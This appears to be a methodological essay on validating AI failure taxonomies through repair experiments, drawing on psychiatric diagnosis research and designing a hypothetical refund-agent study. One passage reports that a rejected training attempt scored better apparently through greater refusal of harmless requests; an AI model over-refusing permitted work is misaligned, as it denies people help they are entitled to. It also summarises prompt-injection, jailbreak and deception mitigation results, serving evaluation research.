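In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, prompt injection and social bias. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods for a small open model and scoring the results on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

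Chen and colleagues do not report testing each method on the other nine failures, which would have shown whether the ten categories need different treatments. Each run measured only the failure it targeted and general abilities such as mathematics, and the researchers acknowledge that a method could have caused a different failure without affecting the score. The published results cannot substitute for such a test, because the ten failures were studied in five different models.

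Someone could still run the test by taking one model that exhibits all ten failures, training ten copies of it, each with a different method, and running all ten sets of benchmarks on every copy. Of the 100 results, 10 would show a method's effect on the failure it was meant to reduce, and 90 would show its effect on another failure. If the sycophancy method reduced deception as much as the deception method did, and the reverse was also true, there would be little reason to treat those two failures separately. The methods are programs that can train other models, and the researchers have already rerun the selected ones on larger models.

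The researchers also had to decide in advance which failures share a mechanism, because each unseen benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents were working on. For example, they distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that follows an instruction to lie, and note that a fix for one may not work on the other. This was a sensible way to test whether a method works in new situations, but it means that success on the unseen benchmark supports a narrower category than "deception", and the study does not test whether the two kinds of lying belong together.

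A method can even fail to transfer within such a category. In a separate run, the agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the second score got worse. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods had almost no average effect on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

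Because of these failures to transfer, an experimenter should confirm that a method works throughout its own category before running the larger test. If a prompt-injection method does not work on other prompt-injection benchmarks, its failure on sycophancy is no evidence that the two categories differ. The methods developed on several benchmarks are better candidates, because they improved results on at least one benchmark that the agents had not seen.

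Chen and colleagues also ran the agents on ten problems at once. The list was different and included self-harm, sexual content and misinformation. These runs used two larger models and simulated conversations in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour. All ten problems improved in 116 of 340 attempts on the smaller model and in 141 of 227 on the larger one. This shows that the problems can improve together, but not that they are the same problem, because the agents designed each attempt to improve all ten.

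The rejected attempts show why a transfer test needs harmless requests. The researchers rejected any model that had become significantly more likely to refuse requests it should answer. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt failed this check. It did better than the best accepted attempt on nine of the ten problems, as these examples show:

| Problem | Gap closed by the best accepted attempt | Gap closed by the rejected attempt |
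|---|---|---|
| Harmful assistance | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

Greater caution may explain much of this broad improvement. If so, a test that left out harmless requests would show one treatment working on nearly everything, which might wrongly suggest merging the categories.

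### What incident databases contain

Incidents offer evidence from outside the laboratory, but they are an uneven sample. A failure enters a database only if someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and reports it. Courts publish their decisions, for example, so invented citations in legal filings easily become news, while the same error in a private memo may never become public. If 50% of 100 court incidents and 1% of 1,000 memo incidents are reported, the database will contain 50 court incidents and 10 memo incidents.

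Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 news articles from three incident databases to test whether an existing MIT taxonomy could describe how people and organisations respond to incidents. MIT's researchers had built the taxonomy by sorting 831 measures proposed in 13 published frameworks into four categories and 23 subcategories. It classifies responses to failures rather than the failures themselves, but the comparison shows how categories built from the literature can fare against real events.

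The language model GPT-5-mini extracted responses from about 6,900 of the articles and drafted new categories from them. The researchers compared the drafts with MIT's taxonomy and added whatever did not fit, which gave four new categories: restrictions on the system or its use, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial of responsibility. They also added two subcategories to existing categories. GPT-5-mini then applied the extended taxonomy to the responses and assigned 23,994 labels, of which 9,629, or 40%, belonged to new subcategories. The paper reports an increase of 67%, which is those 9,629 labels divided by the 14,365 in the old subcategories.

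This is reasonable evidence that the original taxonomy was incomplete, since MIT's researchers had not used these articles to build it. A list of recommended safety measures would naturally omit lawsuits and denials. The 40% figure is less certain, because GPT-5-mini might have put some of those responses in an old subcategory if no new one had been available.

The same articles provide much weaker evidence for the extended taxonomy, because they supplied its new categories and one model both drafted and applied those categories. Popchanovska and colleagues checked samples of the labels by hand and revised the instructions until they were satisfied, which has the same weakness as revising definitions until raters agree. Changing the instructions altered each category's share by only 1 to 3%, but this does not show that the labels are correct. Despite the paper's title, the labels record what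 people did after an incident but not whether it worked.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts reports from one of the same databases, the AI Incident Database, by the harm they describe. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 kinds of harm, including physical injury and financial loss, each with five levels of severity. Ten came from an earlier taxonomy, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, harm to knowledge, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model assigns the ratings. MIT says the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not yet appeared.

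MIT warns that reporting is voluntary, the sample is biased, reports vary in quality and some ratings are probably wrong. It describes the trends as only "indicative". The tracker also misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. It is further limited as a test of a failure taxonomy because harms are not causes. An invented fact and a malicious instruction can both lead to financial loss, and the same invented fact can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Severity could still serve as an external measure for categories based on causes, if the people assigning the causes do not see the severity ratings.

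### Testing categories on later incidents

Incidents that happen after a taxonomy is published can serve as held-out data, because its authors could not have adjusted the categories to fit them. The investigator fixes the definitions on a set date and collects incidents that occurred after it. The date of the event matters more than the date of the report, because a late report may describe an incident the authors already knew about. If a language model helped to write the categories, the incidents should also be later than its training data. Raters then assign each incident to a category or record that none fits.

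Coverage of the later incidents is a lenient test if the categories are broad. Predicting something about those incidents is a more demanding test. For example, a taxonomy might imply that leaks through a connected tool will recur after a company retrains its model but stop after it restricts the tool's access. An investigator could write down this prediction, then check whether leaks recur after each response. This comparison would be weaker than an experiment because companies choose their own responses and may retrain their models only after the worst leaks.

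Popchanovska and colleagues do not describe splitting their articles by date, and MIT's description of its harm categories does not include a test on later incidents. The researchers could use their articles for such a test. They could rebuild the extended taxonomy from the earlier articles, keep it unchanged, and count how many responses in the later ones still need a new category. They would first have to remove repeated coverage, because articles about the same incident could otherwise appear in both groups.

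Microsoft's revision comes closer to a test on later evidence, although it used red-team findings instead of incidents. The company published its predictions in April 2025, attacked real systems for a year and reported that the findings "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" and revealed failures it had not expected. Microsoft does not say which predictions failed or how it decided. A list of the original categories, with the number of attempts and successes for each, would let readers judge the result.

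Even then, Microsoft's red team may have used the first version to decide what to attack, which would have made its categories more likely to appear in the findings. Incidents reported by other organisations would be a more independent check. The second version can be checked only against incidents after its publication in June 2026, because Microsoft drew on earlier ones when it chose the new categories.

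## Treatment response as a test of psychiatric categories

Psychiatrists have tested categories built from symptoms for much longer than AI developers have. They sort patients mainly by symptoms because few mental disorders have a known cause or a laboratory test. Since about 1970, they have compared these diagnoses with other facts about patients, such as family history, the course of the illness and the treatments that help. Treatment response most closely parallels testing a failure taxonomy with repairs, and psychiatrists have found it useful but hard to interpret.

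### How treatment response became a criterion

Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, of Washington University in St. Louis, published the first systematic method for validating psychiatric diagnoses in 1970. According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, their group thought that existing diagnoses rested more on clinical opinion than on research. Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, lists the five phases of their method:

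- clinical description of the disorder
- laboratory studies
- delimitation from other disorders
- follow-up studies of how patients fare over time
- family studies of whether relatives have the same disorder

Robins and Guze's list does not include response to treatment, although *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (2025) attributes it to them. Kenneth Kendler added it ten years later, when he replaced their phases with eight "validators", types of evidence about the period before, during or after diagnosis. He grouped response to treatment with the evidence about the period after diagnosis.

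The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's official classification. Kendler helped write the guidelines for changes to its fifth edition and chaired the committee that reviewed the evidence for those changes. The current guide to proposing a change lists eleven validators, six of which, including response to treatment, have high priority. Rodríguez Puente points out that the guide does not explain why those six have high priority.

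Robins and Guze expected researchers to revise a diagnosis when the evidence did not support it, and then to test it again. Each revision of a diagnosis or a failure category needs a test on new cases.

Many diagnoses have done badly on the original criteria. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* reports that no laboratory abnormality is specific to one psychiatric disorder, that patients usually meet the definitions of several disorders, and that many diagnoses change over time. The validators can also conflict. Kendler described two ways of dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. One did better on reliability and follow-up, while the other gave more stable diagnoses and ran more strongly in families. In 2021 he and Miriam Solomon concluded that evidence alone could not settle which validators should count for more. Someone testing a failure taxonomy would also have to choose between validators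 if two categories needed different repairs but looked identical inside the model.

### Imipramine and panic

As an example of this test succeeding, psychiatrists usually cite Donald Klein's work with the drug imipramine, which began around 1960 at Hillside Hospital in New York. Many psychiatrists then regarded a panic attack as an extreme form of ordinary anxiety. Klein gave imipramine, now classed as an antidepressant, to patients who had repeated attacks. The attacks stopped, but the patients remained anxious between them and dreaded the next one. If panic were only very strong anxiety, a drug that stopped the attacks should have eased the milder anxiety too. Sedatives seemed to calm patients between attacks without preventing the attacks.

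Klein set out the argument in 1964 in *Delineation of Two Drug-Responsive Anxiety Syndromes*. In 1980 the third edition of the DSM divided "anxiety neurosis" into panic disorder and generalized anxiety disorder.

Klein's observation was persuasive because both kinds of anxiety occurred in the same patients, so differences between patients could not explain why the drug affected only one kind. However, he proposed the division after seeing how these patients responded, so it needed testing on other patients. Later trials weakened both halves of the contrast. Alprazolam, from the same class of drugs as many common sedatives, prevented panic attacks. Imipramine did better than a placebo in patients who had generalized anxiety disorder but not panic disorder.

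The DSM still separates the two diagnoses, but the drug evidence for doing so is weaker than it looked in 1964. Klein's contrast held for the particular drugs and doses he compared.

### Drugs that help with many diagnoses

Most psychiatric drugs are less selective than imipramine first appeared to be. Paroxetine, an antidepressant in the class of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, has US approval for depression, panic disorder, social anxiety disorder, generalized anxiety disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. A doctor who sees a patient improve on paroxetine therefore learns little about which of these disorders the patient has.

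Approvals can also make a drug seem more specific than it is. According to *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness*, a 1962 amendment to US drug law required prescription drugs to treat specific diseases. This gives companies a reason to run a separate trial for each diagnosis. A successful trial in patients with panic disorder shows that the drug helps them, but not that it helps them more than it helps patients with other diagnoses.

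Some researchers have taken a shared response to treatment as a sign of a shared mechanism. *When can an AI agent serve as a model of human psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an example from schizophrenia research. In 1958, Connell reported 42 patients whose amphetamine-induced psychosis looked the same as paranoid schizophrenia. The drugs that relieved schizophrenia also relieved amphetamine psychosis, and Snyder argued from this that the two conditions had a common mechanism.

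The strength of that argument depends on how selective the drugs are. The same drugs also calm people with mania, and aspirin lowers a fever whether the cause is influenza or an infected wound. The stronger model in Jin and colleagues' experiments was a similarly broad treatment.

### Four subtypes of depression

If existing diagnoses group patients badly, researchers can look for better groups in biological data and then test them against treatment response. Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, did this with brain scans. They recorded the activity of 258 brain regions while people rested and measured how closely each pair's activity rose and fell together, which gave about 33,000 measurements of "connectivity" for each person. Clinicians had also scored the patients on the 17 symptoms in the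 Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression.

To look for subtypes, the researchers took 220 patients from two sites and kept only the connections that correlated with at least one symptom. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which searches for a weighted sum of the connections and a weighted sum of the symptoms that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. If X holds the patients' connectivity measurements and Y their symptom scores, the method chooses the weights a and b that maximize

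correlation(Xa, Yb)

It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Drysdale and colleagues used the first two pairs. One linked connectivity mainly to loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and the other linked it to anxiety and insomnia.

Each patient now had two connectivity scores. A clustering algorithm repeatedly merged patients with similar scores into larger groups, and the researchers stopped at four groups, which they called "biotypes". They chose four because it gave the highest ratio of variation between groups to variation within them, and left enough patients in each to compare the groups.

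They then looked at 124 patients who had had five weeks of transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that sends magnetic pulses through the scalp to a chosen part of the brain. They counted a patient as improved if the patient's total Hamilton score fell by more than 25%.

| Biotype | More pronounced symptoms | Patients treated | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anxiety, fatigue | 40 | 33 (82.5%) |
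| 2 | Fatigue | 16 | 4 (25.0%) |
| 3 | Loss of pleasure, slowed movement | 41 | 25 (61.0%) |
| 4 | Anxiety, loss of pleasure, slowed movement | 27 | 8 (29.6%) |

Chance would very rarely produce differences this large (p ≈ 0.00001). Response to stimulation played no part in forming the clusters, so it is close to an external measure. There is some overlap, because the Hamilton scale both helped select the connections and measured the improvement. Initial severity does not seem to explain the result, since biotypes 1, 3 and 4 were about equally severe but responded very differently.

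The comparison's main weakness is that it involved only one treatment, so it cannot show an interaction between biotype and treatment. Patients in biotype 1 might have recovered more often on any treatment or with no treatment at all.

Drysdale and colleagues also trained a program to predict who would improve. It was right for 62.6% of patients using symptoms, 78.3% using connectivity, and 89.6% using connectivity and biotype together. In 30 new patients, the combined version was right about as often. A biotype also summarizes a patient's position on the two connectivity scores, so the gain from adding it may come from that information rather than from the boundaries between biotypes. A fairer test would give the program those two scores first and then check whether adding the biotype improved its predictions.

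Other checks in the study have the same limitation. When 50 patients had a second scan several weeks later, 90% were assigned to the same biotype as before. This suggests their scores were fairly steady, but steady scores would keep most patients in the same biotype even if the boundaries between biotypes were arbitrary.

### What failed in the re-examination

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, applied the same procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, an anxiety disorder or both. They selected the 150 of 37,675 connections most closely related to symptoms, then ran the canonical correlation analysis. The first two correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, higher than in the original study.

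Correlations this high can arise by chance when there are nearly as many measurements as patients. With 187 patients, the best-fitting weighted sum of 150 random measurements would be expected to explain 150/186, or about 81%, of the variation in any single variable, which is a correlation of about 0.90. Weighting the 17 symptoms to maximize the correlation raises it further. Dinga and colleagues note that textbooks recommend 10 to 42 patients per variable, while the original procedure had about 1.3.

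To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the symptom scores so that each patient's scan was paired with someone else's symptoms, then repeated the selection and the analysis on 1,999 shuffled data sets. The first correlation was at least as high as the real one in about 64% of them. The conventional test gave p < 0.0001 for the original data because it did not account for picking the 150 most promising connections.

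The relationship also disappeared in patients whose data had not been used to find it. The researchers divided the sample into ten parts, chose the connections and weights using nine of them, and calculated the correlations in the tenth. They repeated this with each part as the test set, and the correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

Three clusters fitted the Dutch patients best. The researchers then tested this result against a null model, a simulation of data with no clusters. They drew samples of 187 points from a single two-dimensional bell curve with the same overall spread as the real data, and ran the clustering algorithm on each. On the measure that Drysdale and colleagues had used to choose four clusters, about 45% of these samples scored as well as the real patients. On a second measure, 19% did. The data therefore gave no reason to prefer three groups to a continuum.

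The groups were also unstable. Leaving out a single patient and repeating the whole procedure greatly changed the weights and moved other patients between clusters. Drysdale and colleagues had checked stability only after selecting the connections and calculating the weights, so they missed the instability of those steps.

Dinga and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the biotypes. The original patients all had active depression that had resisted treatment, whereas about 30% of the Dutch patients were no longer depressed when scanned and a quarter had only an anxiety disorder. The Dutch patients also rated their own symptoms. Any of these differences might have hidden a real pattern. In the original study, patients who were left out of the clustering and later assigned to biotypes by their scans alone had symptoms similar to those of the original members. Dinga and colleagues accept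 this as indirect evidence of a link between connectivity and symptoms, but they object that neither the link nor the differences in treatment response require four separate groups.

They did not test treatment response, but they suggest that the chance of improving probably changes smoothly with the two connectivity scores. Under the biotype system, if a patient's scores moved slightly across the border from biotype 1 to biotype 2, the predicted chance of improvement would drop from about 80% to about 20%. A prediction based on the scores themselves would hardly change.

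Several members of the original team later addressed the statistical problem in *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues). They recommend a version of canonical correlation analysis that penalizes large weights, and report that it gives higher correlations in held-out data and selects more consistent connections. This answers the objection about overfitting, but a more reliable pair of scores could still describe a continuum.

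Other teams have found different numbers of subtypes. *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach* (Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2018) found three using 67 patients and 67 healthy people. HMP Global Learning Network's *Functional MRI analysis uncovers two neurophysiological subtypes* describes a study of 1,148 patients that found two. The teams used different data and methods, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they do not confirm Drysdale and colleagues' four groups either.

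*Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (2024) reports six biotypes in 801 patients. It includes several treatments, so it comes closer to the test that the magnetic stimulation study lacked. Inside Precision Medicine reports that one biotype did better than the others on the antidepressant venlafaxine, while another did better on talk therapy. This suggests an interaction between biotype and treatment, but the same treatment might still be best for both biotypes. Suppose venlafaxine helps 70% of the first biotype and 60% of the second, while talk therapy helps 40% of the first and 50% of the second. Each biotype then does better than the other on one treatment, but venlafaxine is the better choice for both.

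### Validity and utility

Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky argued in a 2003 paper, *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, that psychiatrists often confuse the validity of a diagnosis with its utility. In their account, a diagnosis is valid if a natural boundary separates the disorder from neighbouring ones. The evidence could be a "zone of rarity", meaning that few patients have symptoms that fall between the disorders, or a known biological difference such as an abnormal chromosome. A diagnosis has utility if a doctor can use it to predict something worthwhile about the course of a patient's illness or its response to treatment. They thought many psychiatric diagnoses were useful but few had been shown to be valid in this sense.

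Whether a diagnosis has a natural boundary is a separate question from whether it helps doctors treat people. Down's syndrome has a clear boundary, because people with it carry extra material from chromosome 21, but no drug reverses the condition. High blood pressure has no natural boundary, since doctors choose a cut-off on a continuous scale, but the diagnosis is very useful for deciding whom to treat.

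By Kendell and Jablensky's standard, a difference in treatment response is mainly evidence of a category's utility. Similarly, if a repair's effect depends on the failure category, the AI failure taxonomy is useful, but this does not establish a natural boundary between categories. The DSM guide instead counts treatment response as a validator and asks for separate evidence of clinical utility.

For many purposes, a useful prediction is enough. *Imaging the Future of Major Depression* contrasts the search for a new biological classification with a more practical search for brain measurements that predict which treatment will help a patient. A developer choosing a repair could likewise predict its result directly from features of the trace. The categories would be worth keeping only if they made the prediction more accurate or easier to use.

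### Diagnoses for AI models

Treatment response can be especially misleading when researchers give psychiatric diagnoses to language models. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a 2025 experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose to the high-anxiety range after a story about a traumatic event, and fell part of the way back when a relaxation text followed the story. The model could have produced both changes by imitating its training text, which describes how people answer such questionnaires after trauma and after relaxation. The fall in score therefore does not show that the model had a condition that responded to treatment. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out imitation.

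*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) borrows the format of medical case reports and proposes diagnoses specific to AI models. It describes 20 cases: eight from observations of deployed agents, eight from laboratory experiments and four from published sources. It sorts them into five categories, including "Context & Memory Conditions" and "Shell-Core Override Pathology". The "Core" is the model's weights, and the "Shell" includes its instructions and surroundings.

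The categories are meant to group failures by cause. Jeong points out that two models may both invent facts, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions press it to answer even when it lacks the information. The five categories were derived from the same 20 cases they now organize, so how well they fit those cases doesn't test whether they are valid. Jeong calls the classification a working hypothesis and rates most of the cases at the lowest two of four levels of evidence. One case reaches the third level, which requires a controlled experiment, and none reaches the fourth, which requires independent replication. Most of the work so far corresponds to clinical description in Robins and Guze's method.

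The controlled experiment showed that instructions could override a model's usual cooperative behaviour in games. An index of how strongly the instructions influenced the model ranged from 0.75 in the Trust Game, in which players gain by trusting each other, to 0.10 in chess. This is evidence that instructions can cause the behaviour and that their effect depends on the task, but it does not show that the other four categories have different causes. Treatment response would add little here because the condition is defined as behaviour caused by the instructions, and the experiment identified it by comparison with the model's default behaviour. Removing the instructions should therefore cure it by definition.

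A companion paper, Jeong's *Model Medicine* (2026), sets out the wider theory. Jeong uses 60 controlled experiments with 720 agents to argue that a model's behaviour depends on both its weights and its surroundings. The paper also presents a working tool for examining activity inside models, with four example cases. Jeong acknowledges that the diagnostic criteria have had little testing and calls the framework that links diagnoses to treatments "entirely theoretical".

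That framework contains a prediction that could fail. In *M-CARE*, Jeong says that retraining is an inefficient treatment for problems that come from the instructions (Shell), and that new instructions can at best relieve problems that come from the weights (Core). An experimenter could take models that invent facts, diagnose each model's problem as Core or Shell, and remove the pressure to answer from all their instructions. If the diagnoses are right, invented facts should decrease much more in the models with Shell problems than in those with Core problems.

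## Designing a validation study

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message and the shop's policy, searches the order records and updates a database. Its developers have read many traces of failed runs and want to test two of the categories they wrote:

- "Forgotten condition" means that the agent has read a condition, such as a 30-day limit on refunds, and then breaks it.
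- "Partial result" means that a tool returns only part of what the agent asked for, such as 20 of a customer's 63 orders, and the agent acts as though it had everything.

They have a fix in mind for each. Just before the agent acts, a reminder repeats the conditions in the request and the policy. A completeness check has the agent compare the latest tool result with what it asked for and fetch anything missing. The shop and its figures are hypothetical.

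### The claim and its rivals

The developers begin with the falsifiable claim that, for this agent and this kind of task, the reminder repairs more forgotten conditions than the completeness check does, but fewer partial results.

The developers also write down what they would expect if the claim were wrong. If the categories have no bearing on repair, each fix will work equally often in both categories. If failures differ only in severity, one category may be harder to repair, but the same fix will probably work best in both. To measure severity, the developers run each test task five more times without changes and count the failures. A rival taxonomy could sort failures by whether the trace contains an error message, a distinction that predicted much of the richer harness's success in Jin and colleagues' study. If that distinction explains the results, the developers' categories will explain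 nothing further.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies of recommended practice in AI evaluation, identifies construct validity as a key challenge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) offers a rubric for judging it. The criteria are precise boundaries, agreement with related measures, separation from neighbouring constructs and tests of other explanations. A novel study need not show agreement with related measures if its authors acknowledge the gap. Most failure taxonomies could qualify for this exemption, but their developers would do better to test for agreement anyway.

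### Separate test data

The developers wrote the categories from runs up to the end of June, so they test the categories on failures from July onwards. The later tasks involve new customers and products, because requests written from one template share the same difficulties. Half the test failures come from a model that produced none of the earlier traces, in case the categories describe errors specific to one model.

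A team that uses a fixed benchmark can separate the tasks instead. For SQuAD, Jin and colleagues drew training and validation questions from different articles. They also published the list of tasks in each split so readers could check for overlap.

If the shop's developers redefine "partial result" after seeing which fixes worked, they will need new failures to test the revised definition. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, applies the same rule to changes in the system itself.

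### Frozen definitions and labels

Definitions are easier to freeze when they consist of questions with yes or no answers. *AgentRx* (2026) uses a checklist of this kind. Its questions include whether the agent had received relevant tool output before the failing decision, and whether a malformed call or a connection fault was the main cause instead. The shop's developers write three questions for each category:

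| Forgotten condition | Partial result |
|---|---|
| Had the agent read the condition? | Did a tool return less than the agent asked for? |
| Did its action break the condition? | Did the result show that something was missing? |
| Would a complete tool result have left the error in place? | Did the agent act without fetching the rest? |

Two people independently answer the questions for every test failure and mark the step at which the agent made the wrong decision. A third person settles disagreements. Each fix has to reach the agent just before the marked step. In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators chose the same step in 73.88% of failures, so the developers need a rule for when annotators choose different steps, such as taking the earlier one. The developers store all the labels before trying any fix.

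Some failures will meet both definitions, so the raters record both labels for them. Forcing each failure into one category would make the results depend on which category comes first, as they did in Beesetty's study. The main comparison uses only failures with a single label. Those with both labels form a third group, and the prediction for this group is that few will respond to either fix alone and more will respond to the two together. Separating them makes the main result clearer, but if half the failures have both labels, it covers only the other half.

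Overlap between categories also affects how the developers report frequencies. Suppose that of 100 failed runs, 60 contain only a forgotten condition, 20 only a partial result and 20 both. Then 80% of runs contain a forgotten condition and 40% a partial result. *UniACE* instead divides each category's count by the total number of labels, which would give 67% and 33%. A developer who reads those figures as shares of failed runs will underestimate both problems.

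Another option is to split runs into separate faults before labelling them. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, a language model that was not shown the taxonomy split 467 reports from software projects into steps with one fault each. The analysis covers 1,196 failure episodes. Splitting works well for counting faults but is less useful for testing fixes, because a run with two faults will still fail if a fix removes only one.

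### External measures

The main external measure is whether a fix leaves the database in the correct state, which a program checks by comparing the final records with the correct ones. Neither the definitions nor the labels use this result, because the raters finish before anyone tries a fix.

The developers add two short tests for each failed run. In the first, the model reads the run's request and policy, then several pages of unrelated text, and lists the conditions it was given. In the second, it reads a shortened copy of one of the run's tool results and says whether anything is missing. A program scores both tests against known answers. If the categories are right, the model will miss more conditions from runs labelled "forgotten condition" and overlook more gaps in runs labelled "partial result". Together, the two tests provide the convergent and discriminant evidence that Campbell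 and Fiske recommended.

The number of tool calls and an LLM judge's rating of how carefully the agent worked are convenient measures, but neither is independent of the labels. An agent labeled "partial result" failed to fetch the rest of a result, so it made fewer tool calls by definition. The LLM judge would base its rating on the same trace that the raters read. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that agreement between indicators supports validity only if there is a substantive explanation of why they measure the intended property. The developers can write that explanation in a sentence or two for each measure.

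*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also asks whether an evaluation covers everything it claims to measure. Trying fixes cannot show this, so the developers separately report the share of the July failures that fit neither category.

### Registered predictions

Preregistration means recording the predictions and the analysis plan before seeing the results. The developers predict the following repair rates:

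| | Reminder | Completeness check | Neutral message | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten condition | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Partial result | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The neutral message is as long as the others and tells the agent to carry on with the task. Like the condition with no message, it shows how often a failed run succeeds by luck. If the predictions are right, about half the repairs by the matched fix would have happened without it, and the mismatched fix doesn't help.

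A matched fix may also fail because it is badly written. To check for this, the developers create failures with a known cause. They take successful runs and either bury a condition under unrelated text until the agent violates it or cut a tool result short. If the reminder cannot fix the forgotten conditions they created, its failure on real ones is little evidence against the category. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method by Kaplan with the same safeguards: a comparison in which no difference exists, positive controls, and limits set in advance on how small a difference must be to count as none.

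The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) allows for a similar problem by counting "premise not met" as a result if the conditions for the main test do not arise. The researchers also recorded a hash of each script, a code computed from the file's contents, and the analysis stops if a script no longer matches its hash. Readers can check a copy of the plan against its published hash, but they cannot check when the researchers wrote it, because only their private repository records the time.

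A public registry would give the plan an independent date. A dishonest team could still run the study first and register the plan afterwards. The shop's developers can make this harder by registering the plan at the end of June, before the test failures exist.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary. That seems right for this study, because the developers could try 20 wordings of the reminder in an afternoon and report only the one that favoured their categories. Some researchers disagree and think preregistration has little value when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Publication venues for AI research did not require it, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

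### The number of failures

With the predicted rates, the category-by-intervention interaction is 40 points. A cell is one combination of category and fix. If each of the four cells contains 100 separate failures, the standard error of the interaction is

√[(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 100] = 0.089

or about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 22 to 58 points, which is wide but far from zero.

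Smaller interactions need many more failures. With repair rates of 30, 25, 25 and 30%, the interaction is 10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the two-sided 5% level, each cell needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.10²

or about 620 failures, which is nearly 2,500 in total. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 100 failures per cell, the chance of detecting the interaction would be only about 20%.

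To decide whether such a small interaction matters, the developers calculate how many more failures they would repair by choosing the fix by category. If the categories are equally common and the predicted rates are right, choosing by category repairs 40% of failures, while using one fix for everything repairs 30%. With rates of 30% and 25%, the interaction is 10 points and the gain is only 2.5 points. The developers decide that a smaller gain would not justify the labelling, so they set their threshold at an interaction of 10 points.

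Label errors further increase the number of failures needed. If the raters are right 90% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.64, a true interaction of 40 points will measure about 32, and one of 10 points will measure about 8. Detecting the 10-point interaction then takes about 980 failures per cell.

Part of the claim is that each fix leads in its own category, which is harder to establish than the interaction. These label errors shrink each lead from 20 points to 16. With 100 separate failures per cell, the developers would have a 94% chance of detecting the interaction but only a 50% chance of detecting both leads. With 200 per cell, the chance of detecting both leads rises to 89%.

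*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for trials with human participants, recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims. Using it here would raise the sample size from 620 failures per cell to about 1,060. The stricter level makes sense for a published claim about AI agents in general. A team choosing between two prompts can easily reverse a mistake, so 0.05 is probably enough.

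### Replaying the same failures

The calculations so far assume that each failure receives only one fix. With software such as SymTrace, the developers can replay each failed run up to the wrong decision and then try every fix on it. Two hundred failures can then fill four cells of 100. Comparing the fixes on the same failures also removes some of the noise that comes from differences in difficulty. For repair rates p₁ and p₂, the variance of the difference on one failure is

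p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where r is the correlation between the two outcomes. If r is 0.3, the standard error of the 40-point interaction falls from 8.9 to 7.5 points. Without label errors, detecting the 10-point interaction takes about 440 failures per category, or 880 in total instead of nearly 2,500. If r is zero, the developers still need only half as many failures as before, because each one serves in two cells.

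They decide to collect 200 single-label failures from each category and replay each one under all four conditions, for a total of 1,600 replays.

Money is better spent on replaying new failures than on repeating each replay, unless new failures are scarce. Repeats of the same failure tend to have similar results, because some failures are easy to repair every time and others never are. Three repeats that correlate at 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.5 separate failures, by the same formula as for judges with correlated errors. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeats as independent makes standard errors too small.

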